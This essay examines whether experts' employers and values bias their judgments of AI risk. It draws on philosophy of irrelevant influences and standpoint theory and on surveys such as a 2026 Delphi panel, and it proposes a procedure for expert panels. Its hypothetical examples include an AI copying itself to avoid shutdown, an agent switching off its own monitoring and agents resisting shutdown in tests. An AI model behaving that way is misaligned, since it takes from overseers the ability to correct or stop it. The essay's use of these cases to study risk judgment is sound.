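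A clear correlation would not prove the theory right, since beliefs about AI could also affect people's values. An experiment could help. Every expert would read the same test result, for instance that an AI system had copied itself to avoid being shut down. Half would read a commentary concluding that governments should license AI developers, and half one concluding that private firms should compete to build defences. If individualists found the result less convincing when the commentary called for licences, and egalitarians found it less convincing when the commentary favoured private firms, their values would be affecting how they judged the evidence. If it made no difference to anyone which commentary they read, in a large enough study, identity-protective cognition would be a poor explanation of how experts judge such results.

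Participants in the adversarial collaboration recorded how they would change their estimates if particular events occurred, which suggests a further test of cultural cognition. A sceptic might promise to become ten times as worried after a finding by METR, then dismiss the finding when it came. People can have good reasons for this, since a real finding comes with details that nobody foresaw. But if they broke such promises mainly when the evidence was unwelcome to people with their values, that would be hard to explain without cultural cognition, and if they kept them whatever their values, that would count against it. The collaboration had too few participants for this test, only 22, and didn't measure their worldviews, so a new project would need many more forecasters and a worldview questionnaire at the start.

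## When a link between position and belief is a bias

Even if a study found that experts' employers or values predicted which AI threat they feared most, those experts could still be right. The link would be a position bias only if people's social position, and not the evidence, had made their beliefs about a risk false or too confident. Philosophers disagree about when the origin of a belief is a reason to suspect such an error.

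### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the belief is true. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study showed that she would otherwise lose the election. Her motive does not make the position wrong. Similarly, an executive who warns about misuse because the warning helps sales may be right about misuse. Personal sacrifice does not make a belief true either, so a researcher who gives up a good salary to warn about extinction may be wrong.

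How someone came to hold a belief is sometimes evidence of whether it is true. If somebody believes that the cat is on the mat because they saw it there from a few feet away in daylight, the belief is very probably true, since people are rarely wrong about such things. Klement thinks it is much harder to use a belief's origin to show that it is false, because that requires showing that it came from a process that is wrong more often than right. Most bad methods are merely haphazard. For example, someone who consults a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, will be right about half the time.

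That figure is misleading for rare events. If only one in a hundred predicted catastrophes would happen, a person who asked the toy about each one would still be right half the time, mostly by dismissing false alarms. But only one in a hundred of the catastrophes they came to believe in would happen. So a listener who learns that somebody's fear has a haphazard origin should go back to the probability they would have given without hearing of it, but has no reason to go lower.

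### Oxford, Harvard and irrelevant influences

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. (Analytic statements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true because of what their words mean, while the truth of synthetic statements also depends on the world.) Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he might do so because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) uses the title phrase for anything that has influenced a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

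Many causes of belief are also good reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, imagines believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both explains the belief and supports it. Likewise, an engineer might fear rogue agents because she watched an AI agent switch off its own monitoring. If she fears them only because her colleagues do, she needs some reason to think they are well informed about the risk.

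If a person would have held a belief whether or not it was true, their holding it is no evidence that it is true. In practice this is a matter of degree. Suppose that 90% of the researchers at some institute would fear rogue agents if the danger were real, and 80% would fear them even if it were not. A listener who gives the danger a 10% chance should raise that estimate only to about 11% on learning that one of these researchers is worried. If the corresponding figures outside the institute are 60% and 20%, learning that an outsider is worried should raise the estimate from 10% to 25%. Learning that a researcher at the institute is not worried should lower it from 10% to about 5%. An opinion that goes against a person's surroundings is therefore stronger evidence than one that fits them.

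The researchers themselves can weigh the arguments as well as one another's opinions. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought this settled the matter, because someone with good reasons for a belief can count it as luck that their upbringing inclined them towards it. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of error. A person who learns that they were hypnotised into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

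She develops the point with an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and conclude that it works. The experimenters then write to say that half of the videos contained hidden cues that made people misread the data, and that they can't tell you which video you saw. You couldn't reasonably reply that pet therapy does work, that you believe it does, and that you must therefore have seen a video without the cues, because that reply relies on the judgment that is now in doubt.

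Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that does not rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. Cohen had such a reason. He considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy, yet at least one of them was turning out students with a mistaken view, and it could easily have been his. He would have had less reason to worry if he had known, say, that Harvard's professors were unusually charismatic and Oxford's were dull, since the Harvard students would then have been more likely to have been swayed by their professors' charm.

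White thinks Cohen's worry really comes from disagreement, because equally able people looked at the same arguments and reached the opposite view. Vavova answers that if a dictator brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but everybody would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. If White were right, an engineer at an AI company or a member of a campaign group would have little to worry about if her peers everywhere agreed with her. If Vavova is right, their agreement is reassuring only if the same influence did not act on all of them.

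Many real cases are less clear than hypnosis. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi discusses "gray cases", in which an irrelevant influence is worrying but does not justify giving up the belief. He argues that the person then has a reason to respond, for example by looking further into the question. Most links between position and AI threat models are probably gray cases, since the surveys found small differences between groups and could seldom show what caused them.

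### What a position can reveal

Social position can also be a source of information, as the UCL survey team assumed when they expected women to worry more about bias. This is the general claim of standpoint theory, which feminist scholars developed from Marxist ideas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* gives an example from the philosopher Terri Elliot. One person walks up to a building and sees an entrance. Another arrives at the same building in a wheelchair and sees a flight of stairs with no ramp, which the first person didn't have to think about.

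In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, the philosopher Sandra Harding (1993) argues that when several teams repeat an experiment, they are fairly likely to catch a bias that only some of them have, because their results will differ, but they will not catch an assumption they all share. She therefore wants researchers to start from the lives of marginalised people, which raise questions that would not occur to people at the centre of society. She doesn't think that marginalised people are automatically right or that all views are equally good. She also doesn't think that only marginalised people can do this work, and points out that Marx was not a factory worker. In her account, marginalised lives supply the problems and the research agendas, but the solutions may have to come from elsewhere.

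Critics see a paradox here, because if nobody can judge from a neutral position, it is unclear how anyone can know that some positions are better than others. One reply is that people can compare what each approach finds. The encyclopedia cites archaeologists who paid attention to gender, looked at evidence such as netting and basketry, and had to re-examine established hypotheses as a result. Other archaeologists could examine the same objects whatever they thought of feminism.

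Standpoint theorists distinguish a standpoint from a perspective. A perspective comes with a person's place in society, while people achieve a standpoint together, through political struggle. This raises a second difficulty, because Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky expected groups that struggle together against an outside danger to exaggerate such dangers. Members may learn at the same meetings both to see a real harm and to overestimate it.

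### If every position is partial

Marxists had explained the ideas of whole classes by their social position. In 1929 the sociologist Karl Mannheim extended this explanation to everybody, including the social scientists who offered it. He made a partial exception for intellectuals, who he thought had no fixed class and so were relatively detached from the interests of others. The surveys of scientists make this exception hard to accept. University toxicologists also have employers, disciplines and sources of funding, and the surveys did not show that their judgments were the unbiased ones.

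Cultural theory must then apply to cultural theorists. Douglas and Wildavsky explained environmentalists' fear of catastrophe by the needs of environmental groups. An environmentalist could answer that two established professors had their own reasons to treat a protest movement as a case of group psychology. This answer doesn't refute the theory, which claims that social position influences which dangers people select, not that every belief with a social origin is false. The theory can be true even if social position also influenced the people who thought of it. But Douglas and Wildavsky can't use it to dismiss their opponents and exempt themselves. They need evidence that people in other positions can check, such as the results of the Norwich survey, including the predictions that failed.

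Mannheim's view also gives nobody a reason to revise any particular belief. Vavova compares two conversations over coffee. In one, a friend remarks that you might both be brains in vats, with a machine feeding you your experiences. In the other, she confesses that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat. The first friend has only mentioned a possibility, while the second has given you evidence that it has a 50% chance of being true. "Everyone has a social position" is like the first friend's remark. If people had to give up every belief whose reliability they could not establish independently, they would have to give up nearly all of them. A critic who accuses someone of position bias therefore needs evidence about that person's position and the particular belief in question.

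### Three questions

These arguments suggest three questions to ask about a belief that seems to depend on social position:

1. Would the belief change if the evidence changed?
2. Does the position give access to relevant evidence?
3. Do people in other positions change their minds when they see that evidence?

Two invented people fear different harms from AI. An engineer at an AI company tests whether AI agents obey instructions to shut down, and thinks there is a 20% chance that a rogue agent will cause a global catastrophe by 2050. An advocate at a welfare-rights charity helps people whose benefits have stopped. He thinks there is a 60% chance that by 2035 automated systems will wrongly cut off at least one claimant in twenty each year. The harm he fears is structural. Nobody wants claimants to go hungry, but the software stops payments whenever two records do not match, as the agency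 ordered, and the agency finds it cheaper to wait for complaints than to check.

A colleague can check whether the engineer's belief would change with the evidence by asking her, before her next test, how each result would change her estimate. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to resist shutdown or comply, and says that resistance would raise her estimate to 30%. Compliance must then lower it to 10%, because her current 20% has to be the average of the two. She may have good reason to distrust the test, since a compliant agent could be pretending, but if compliance would leave her at 20%, resistance should not raise her estimate either.

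The advocate could face the same challenge if an independent audit of randomly chosen claimants found that the system had wrongly cut off one in 500. Would he lower his 60%? He might object that the auditors counted only people who had appealed. That could be fair, and it would be more convincing if he said it before he knew the result.

The engineer and the advocate both see evidence that most people don't. The engineer reads her company's unpublished test records, and the advocate meets people who have lost their income and never appealed. But what they see is not typical. Suppose the system handles 100,000 claimants and wrongly cuts off 1,000 of them. Half of those 1,000 come to the charity, as does one in a thousand of the other claimants. About 83% of the people the advocate meets will then have been wrongly cut off, compared with 1% of all claimants. An official who counts successful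 appeals can make the opposite mistake. If only 50 of the 1,000 appeal and win, the official will put the rate of wrongful decisions at 0.05%. The advocate knows about a harm that the official hardly sees, but neither can tell from their own cases how common it is.

The engineer's cases mislead in a similar way, because she designs her tests to provoke disobedience. The tests can show that an agent will sometimes resist shutdown, but they show much less about how often it would do so in ordinary use, and almost nothing about whether such an agent could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Her position therefore gives her good evidence for only one step of her argument, so her word should count for more on the tests than on the 20%.

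Finally, each can show the evidence to people in other positions. The engineer could give her complete records, including the dull ones, to academic statisticians and to people who doubt that rogue agents are a danger. If they raised their estimates, it would be hard to attribute that to her salary or her friends. If they did not, her evidence might be weak, or they might have biases of their own. A minister who had bought the benefits system would have an obvious motive to reject the advocate's files, so his doubts would count for much less than those of experienced auditors from another country. Even wide agreement is not proof because, as Harding warns, everyone in the audience may share the same assumption.

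If the answers point to a bias, they may not show its direction. The engineer's salary gives her a motive to play down the danger, but colleagues who chose the same work because they were already worried may lead her to exaggerate it. Vavova notes that people generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected them. So it would be a mistake to lower the engineer's 20% just because her position might have distorted it.

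### Estimates and choices of work

A person's probability estimate can be biased even if their choice of work is sound. Suppose the engineer decides that her colleagues have influenced her too much and cuts her estimate from 20% to 2%. She may still be right to keep testing agents, because a 2% chance of a global catastrophe is serious and few other people have her skills. The advocate could likewise cut his estimate from 60% to 10% and carry on with his work, because his clients have already lost their benefits.

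Harding's distinction between problems and solutions helps identify when the link is a bias. It can be useful for people to choose problems that their position has taught them to notice. If everyone studied the danger that experts ranked highest on average, they might miss one that only welfare claimants had noticed. But noticing a problem does not show how likely or widespread it is, so the advocate still needs the audit. Likewise, a person's job does not show how likely they think a danger is. An engineer who works on rogue agents may think them improbable.

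Conversely, the advocate's 60% might be well supported, but he might still work on automated decisions mainly because a foundation pays for projects about AI, even though his clients lose far more money to rent increases. His choice of work can't be a position bias in the strict sense, because it isn't a belief about risk, but it depends on beliefs that can be biased, such as his belief that automation is the greatest threat to his clients' income. The engineer's choice likewise depends on whether she thinks her company is reducing the danger, a point on which Coxon and Hubinger seem to have disagreed.

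## Correcting for position, with a panel of 272 experts as the example

A government deciding which AI dangers to prepare for usually wants the combined judgment of many experts. If social position affects experts' estimates, that judgment depends partly on whom researchers invite. A 2026 study with a panel of 272 experts is a good case for examining how much of that effect researchers can correct.

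### What the panel concluded

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, combined the judgments of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous colleague to sway the rest, and reading the others' reasons can clear up misunderstandings. But the method cannot catch a mistake that nearly everyone on the panel shares. And an expert who revises an answer towards the average may have found the others' reasons convincing or may only want to fit in.

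For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments would take no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The highest level, catastrophe, meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. These all fall far short of human extinction, so the percentages are not comparable with the extinction forecasts from the adversarial collaboration.

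Saeri and colleagues did not use the three threat models. The table is one way to sort five of their risks into them.

| Threat model | Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Rogue agents | AI that pursues its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Structural | Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
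| Structural | Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Misuse or rogue agents | Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |

Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and designing weapons, fit two models because either a criminal or a rogue system could use them.

The differences between threat models are too small to rank them. The 95% confidence intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and concentration of power (12.1% to 24.8%) largely overlap. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included concentration of power. Both shares are about twice the 12.5% expected from random choices, but about three-quarters of the panel left each risk out.

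The study also ranks risks by average severity, which depends on a judgment about how to compare harms. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation with a risk that has a 20% chance of negligible harm (level 1), 30% of minor harm, 30% of substantial harm, 15% of severe harm and 5% of catastrophe (level 5), which gives a score of 2.55. By the same method, a risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe.

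That may be why false information, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, scored 3.44, almost the same as weapons and cyberattacks at 3.49. Someone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes, as many people who fear rogue agents do, would want a scale that separates the two more clearly. Saeri and colleagues also concede that permanent authoritarian rule, which their scale equates with a million deaths, might belong nearer to 100 million. The social position of a scale's designers can therefore affect a ranking before any expert answers.

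### Who was on the panel

Men made up 68.4% of the panel. Of the 227 members who named their type of employer, 44.9% worked at universities, 23.8% at other research organisations, 5.3% in government and 4.0% (nine people) at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems. About 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe, and two were in Africa.

The gender imbalance probably matters less than it seems to. Of the 255 men and women on the panel, 72% were men. Giving the sexes equal weight would move the panel's average by 22% of the gap between men's and women's average estimates. Even if that gap were ten percentage points, the panel's average would shift by only 2.2 points, well within the uncertainty the study reports.

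The panel's experience with AI risk may matter more, though it is less visible. Nearly all the members (98.9%) had worked on AI risk for at least two years, which was one of the two ways to qualify. People who think the subject is overblown seldom work on it for that long. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their own database or on the recommendation of other experts, and 163 of them took part. The remaining 109 or so must have come through professional networks or a public form on which experts could nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who nominated themselves may be more worried than others.

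For most risks, the panel said the greatest responsibility for acting lay with developers of general-purpose AI and with governments, regulators and standards bodies. Nine of its members came from frontier companies and twelve from government, so it was mostly assigning the work to other people. It may still be right, since developers choose how their systems behave. But one panellist argued that users should sometimes bear more responsibility than developers, because a knife-maker held responsible for every stabbing would end up selling blunt knives. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, so two panels could reach different conclusions without either making a factual mistake.

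### A check inside the study

Experts rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about, but everyone chose their top three concerns from all 24. Comparing the two rankings gives a rough check on whether specialists and the wider panel see a danger differently. The largest mismatch Saeri and colleagues mention was over excessive reliance on AI, such as trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency. This risk ranked 20th by severity and eighth by concern.

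Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find dangers outside their own field more striking, or that the severity scale leaves out something they care about. The comparison can't show which explanation is right because both the questions and the people answering them differed. A harm that affects almost everyone a little would score low on severity but could still worry many people. Researchers could test this more cleanly by asking the whole panel to rate the severity of overreliance, then comparing the 111 people who claimed expertise in it with the other 161.

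Because experts rated only their own subjects, each risk also had a different set of judges. Environmental harm had 34 judges, while weapons and cyberattacks had 84. The environmental judges put the chance of a catastrophe at 12% even with pragmatic measures, the same figure that other judges gave for weapons. Saeri and colleagues accept that specialists may be especially concerned about their own subjects. The ranking would still be fair if all specialists exaggerated equally, but nobody knows whether they do.

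Comparing ratings by employer or discipline would help show whether experts' views vary with their position. The study's supplement gives the size of each employer group but not its ratings, and none of the charts described in MIT's *Delphi findings* groups the experts by background. Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, so others could compare employer groups if the files link ratings to employers.

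They would learn little about AI companies, though. If the nine company employees claimed expertise as often as everyone else, only about four of them rated dangerous capabilities. The published confidence intervals imply that individual estimates of the chance of catastrophe had a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points. With four company employees to compare with the rest, even a 25-point gap would probably not reach statistical significance.

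### Changing the weights

An obvious correction is to recalculate a panel's average for a different mix of members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that group A puts the chance of some AI catastrophe at 20% and group B puts it at 8%. A panel that is 70% A and 30% B averages 16.4% (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 8). If the proportions are reversed and everyone's estimate stays the same, the average falls to 11.6%.

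The 4.8-point spread measures how much the result depends on who is on the panel, not which average is nearer the truth. The real chance could be 2% or 40%, and no mixture of A and B could produce either figure.

Pollsters reweight with more confidence because they know from a census, for example, what share of the population is over 65. There is no census of the right experts on AI risk. Machine learning researchers, weapons inspectors and welfare-rights advocates all know something relevant, and choosing each group's share of a panel means deciding whose knowledge counts most. People who hold different threat models already disagree about that.

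Even when everyone agrees on how much weight each group should get, giving a small group a large share makes the average less precise. If researchers gave frontier company employees 30% of the weight in the Delphi study, each of the nine would count about ten times as much as any other member. The weighted average of all 227 people would then be only about as precise as an unweighted average of 82.

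Reweighting is therefore most informative when it changes the answer very little. If every defensible mixture of groups gives an answer between 11% and 13%, the choice of mixture hardly affects the result. But reweighting cannot recover the opinions of people who never took part, such as experts who left the field of AI risk because they stopped believing in the risk.

### Separate results and opposing arguments

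Researchers can avoid choosing weights by publishing each group's results separately. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of forecasts about AI progress, does this. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* compares computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. It makes 408 comparisons, each between two groups on a single question, and 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would have produced about 20, and because the comparisons overlap, the extra twelve are only weak evidence that the groups differ.

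The experts still disagreed widely. The most optimistic quarter expected drugs discovered by AI to bring in at least half of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less. Profession explained little of this disagreement, so adding economists to a panel of computer scientists would probably not have changed its forecasts much. However, these questions were about how fast AI will advance and spread, and people who agree about that could still fear different harms.

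Subgroup results can mislead when the groups are too broad. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the industry average could hide a difference specific to those companies. But if the groups are very small, readers may be able to guess who said what, and people who expect that may answer less frankly.

Reporting each group's results separately shows that the groups disagree but does not resolve the disagreement. To resolve it, researchers can ask each side to state the other's case. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow specialists. The organisers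 then merged groups of superforecasters with groups of specialists, who debated and forecast again. This order is worth copying because it lets researchers record what each group thought before it met the other.

The groups did not converge, and neither did those in the later adversarial collaboration, who had to summarise each other's arguments. Stating the other side's case therefore seems better at ruling out misunderstanding than at producing agreement, and a team that counts agreement as success may end up rewarding politeness. The exercise also fails if people learn to recite an argument without considering it, which opponents can't detect by checking whether the summary is accurate.

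### Scoring forecasts

If two groups cannot persuade each other, their track records might show which deserves more trust. The tournament included questions that would be settled within a few years, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on those settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters matched the specialists overall, but not on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

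| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Progress has not slowed since. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the July 2026 olympiad.

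On each of the four questions, the specialists gave the actual result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. The questions were far from independent, since the same advances in language models raised all four results. It is therefore safer to treat the results as something like one surprise, which should shift trust towards the specialists by perhaps two to four to one. If the questions had been independent, multiplying the ratios would have favoured the specialists by about 65 to 1.

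The results on green technology suggest a reason for caution. Specialists expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be removed from the air, and the specialists were further off. Specialists predicted faster technical progress than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. They may have known more about AI. Or people who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, and the AI specialists may have been lucky.

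Most importantly, the scores did not help with the question that most people wanted to answer. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about catastrophe than the least accurate. Expecting little change also improved people's scores on the settled questions. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not occur. A forecaster could therefore score well by predicting every year that no catastrophe would happen, even if one happened later.

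Regular scoring may still improve forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It cites an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, in which both AI experts and superforecasters at first underestimated benchmark scores. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low. This suggests that experts can learn from prompt feedback, though not every group did. Steinhardt, who reported the results, was himself among the best forecasters.

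The choice of questions can favour one position over another. Benchmark scores are easy to check, so tournaments use many of them. This gives an advantage to people who follow AI systems closely, who may know much less about how society will respond. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey whose combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on the growth of AI revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. A fair tournament would need questions that bear on every threat model, such as losses from AI-assisted fraud, the rate at which agents resist shutdown in an agreed test, and the share of benefit claimants whom automated systems wrongly cut off.

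### Declared interests and clumsy institutions

Scientists commonly declare their funding and competing interests, and Saeri and colleagues do so with some care. The core research team declares no competing interests. Some of the other authors, many of whom served on the panel, may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the data collection, analysis or reporting.

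The paper argues that anonymity and averaging limit the effect of individual interests. This holds for interests that pull in opposite directions, because they partly cancel out, but not for an interest that most members share, and almost everyone on this panel had worked on AI risk. The paper lists its authors' affiliations, so readers know that interests were present. But because the estimates are anonymous, readers can't link any of them to an employer, and so can't adjust for those interests.

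Readers can rarely tell from a declaration, even a complete one, which way an estimate is wrong or by how much. Some will ignore the declaration, and others will use it to dismiss a sound argument. Declarations would be more useful if they included earlier estimates. Suppose the engineer who tests AI agents wrote that she had put the chance of catastrophe at 15% before she joined her company and now puts it at 20%. Readers could then see that most of her worry came before the job, so her colleagues could not have caused that part.

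Cultural theorists propose what they call clumsy institutions, which give every way of life a voice and let none impose its preferred solution. For instance, before a company released a powerful AI model, a regulator could set the tests, as hierarchists would like. Companies could compete to find the cheapest way to pass them, as individualists would like, and campaigners could demand the results and object in public, as egalitarians would like. The theorists hope that each group will notice dangers the others overlook. Fatalists are harder to include because they seldom volunteer, although choosing some participants by lot might bring in a few.

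The case for clumsiness comes mostly from examples that cultural theorists interpreted after the event, a weakness it shares with Adams's account of the seat-belt debate. In practice, panel members chosen for their different worldviews might have similar threat models, because worldview explains so little of what people fear. People who hold only one worldview would also be hard to find, since most of the Norwich residents agreed with several at once.

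Clumsy institutions are better suited to decisions than to estimates. A hierarchist and an egalitarian can reasonably compromise over who inspects a model. But if one thinks the model has a 1% chance of escaping control and the other thinks 30%, the need for compromise does not justify averaging their estimates, because the actual chance does not depend on what either would accept.

### When the minority is right

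One objection to all these corrections is that balance can drown out the few people who are right. Suppose that ten members of a 100-person panel have read confidential test results and put the chance of a disaster at 40%, while the other 90 put it at 5%. The average is 8.5% and the median is 5%, so the ten best-informed people raise the average by only 3.5 percentage points and don't change the median. Similarly, a panel with equal numbers of superforecasters and specialists in the tournament would have given the AI results an average probability of about 17%, a worse forecast than the specialists' own.

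The objection is sound, but it is much easier to apply in hindsight. In 2022 nobody could be sure which group was better at forecasting AI, and combining forecasts is usually a good policy in that situation. When the Forecasting Research Institute took the median of the participants' forecasts, the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. Many groups that believe they know better are wrong, and deferring to every confident minority would mean deferring to them too.

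A team should report the minority's view without assuming that it is right. An average of 21% could mean that everyone on a panel thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, or that about a fifth of them think it is certain and the rest think it is impossible. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about how likely the extreme outcomes were, and an average hides that disagreement. A minority with private evidence should show it to outsiders who have no stake in the answer. If the minority has only a different theory, it can name an event that it expects within two years but the majority doesn't.

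Some decisions cannot wait for that. The Thiokol engineers who warned against launching Challenger would probably have lost a vote among engineers, managers and NASA officials, even if each group had been equally represented. A rule that let a few specialists delay a launch would have protected the crew better than equal representation. Such a rule would also delay some safe launches, so it makes most sense where delay does little harm and failure is irreversible.

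### A procedure for a research team

1. Before recruiting, list the groups whose estimates might differ, and include people who doubt that AI is especially dangerous. Choose the comparisons in advance. If opinions vary as much as they did in the Delphi study, an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap requires about 85 people in each group.
2. Measure worldview before mentioning AI. Record each person's employer, discipline and funding, and what they believed before they took their present job.
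3. Ask everyone, specialist or not, for the probability of the same events, with at least one event for each threat model. Keep deaths, financial losses and political harm apart. Ask separately about people's greatest worry and about who should act.
4. Save the initial estimates before anyone sees another person's answer. Then have participants state an opposing case to an opponent's satisfaction, examine the evidence together and estimate again.
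5. Add questions about each threat model that will have answers within six to 24 months. Score each group on them, and treat the scores as evidence only about the subjects they cover.
6. Publish the full range of estimates in each group, the average under several different weightings, and the reasons of any minority far from that average. Do not offer a single "corrected" figure.
7. Publish the exact questions, the team's own interests and as much of the data as anonymity allows. Readers of the LEAP report noticed that it had presented predictions of how panellists would vote as if they were probabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected it.
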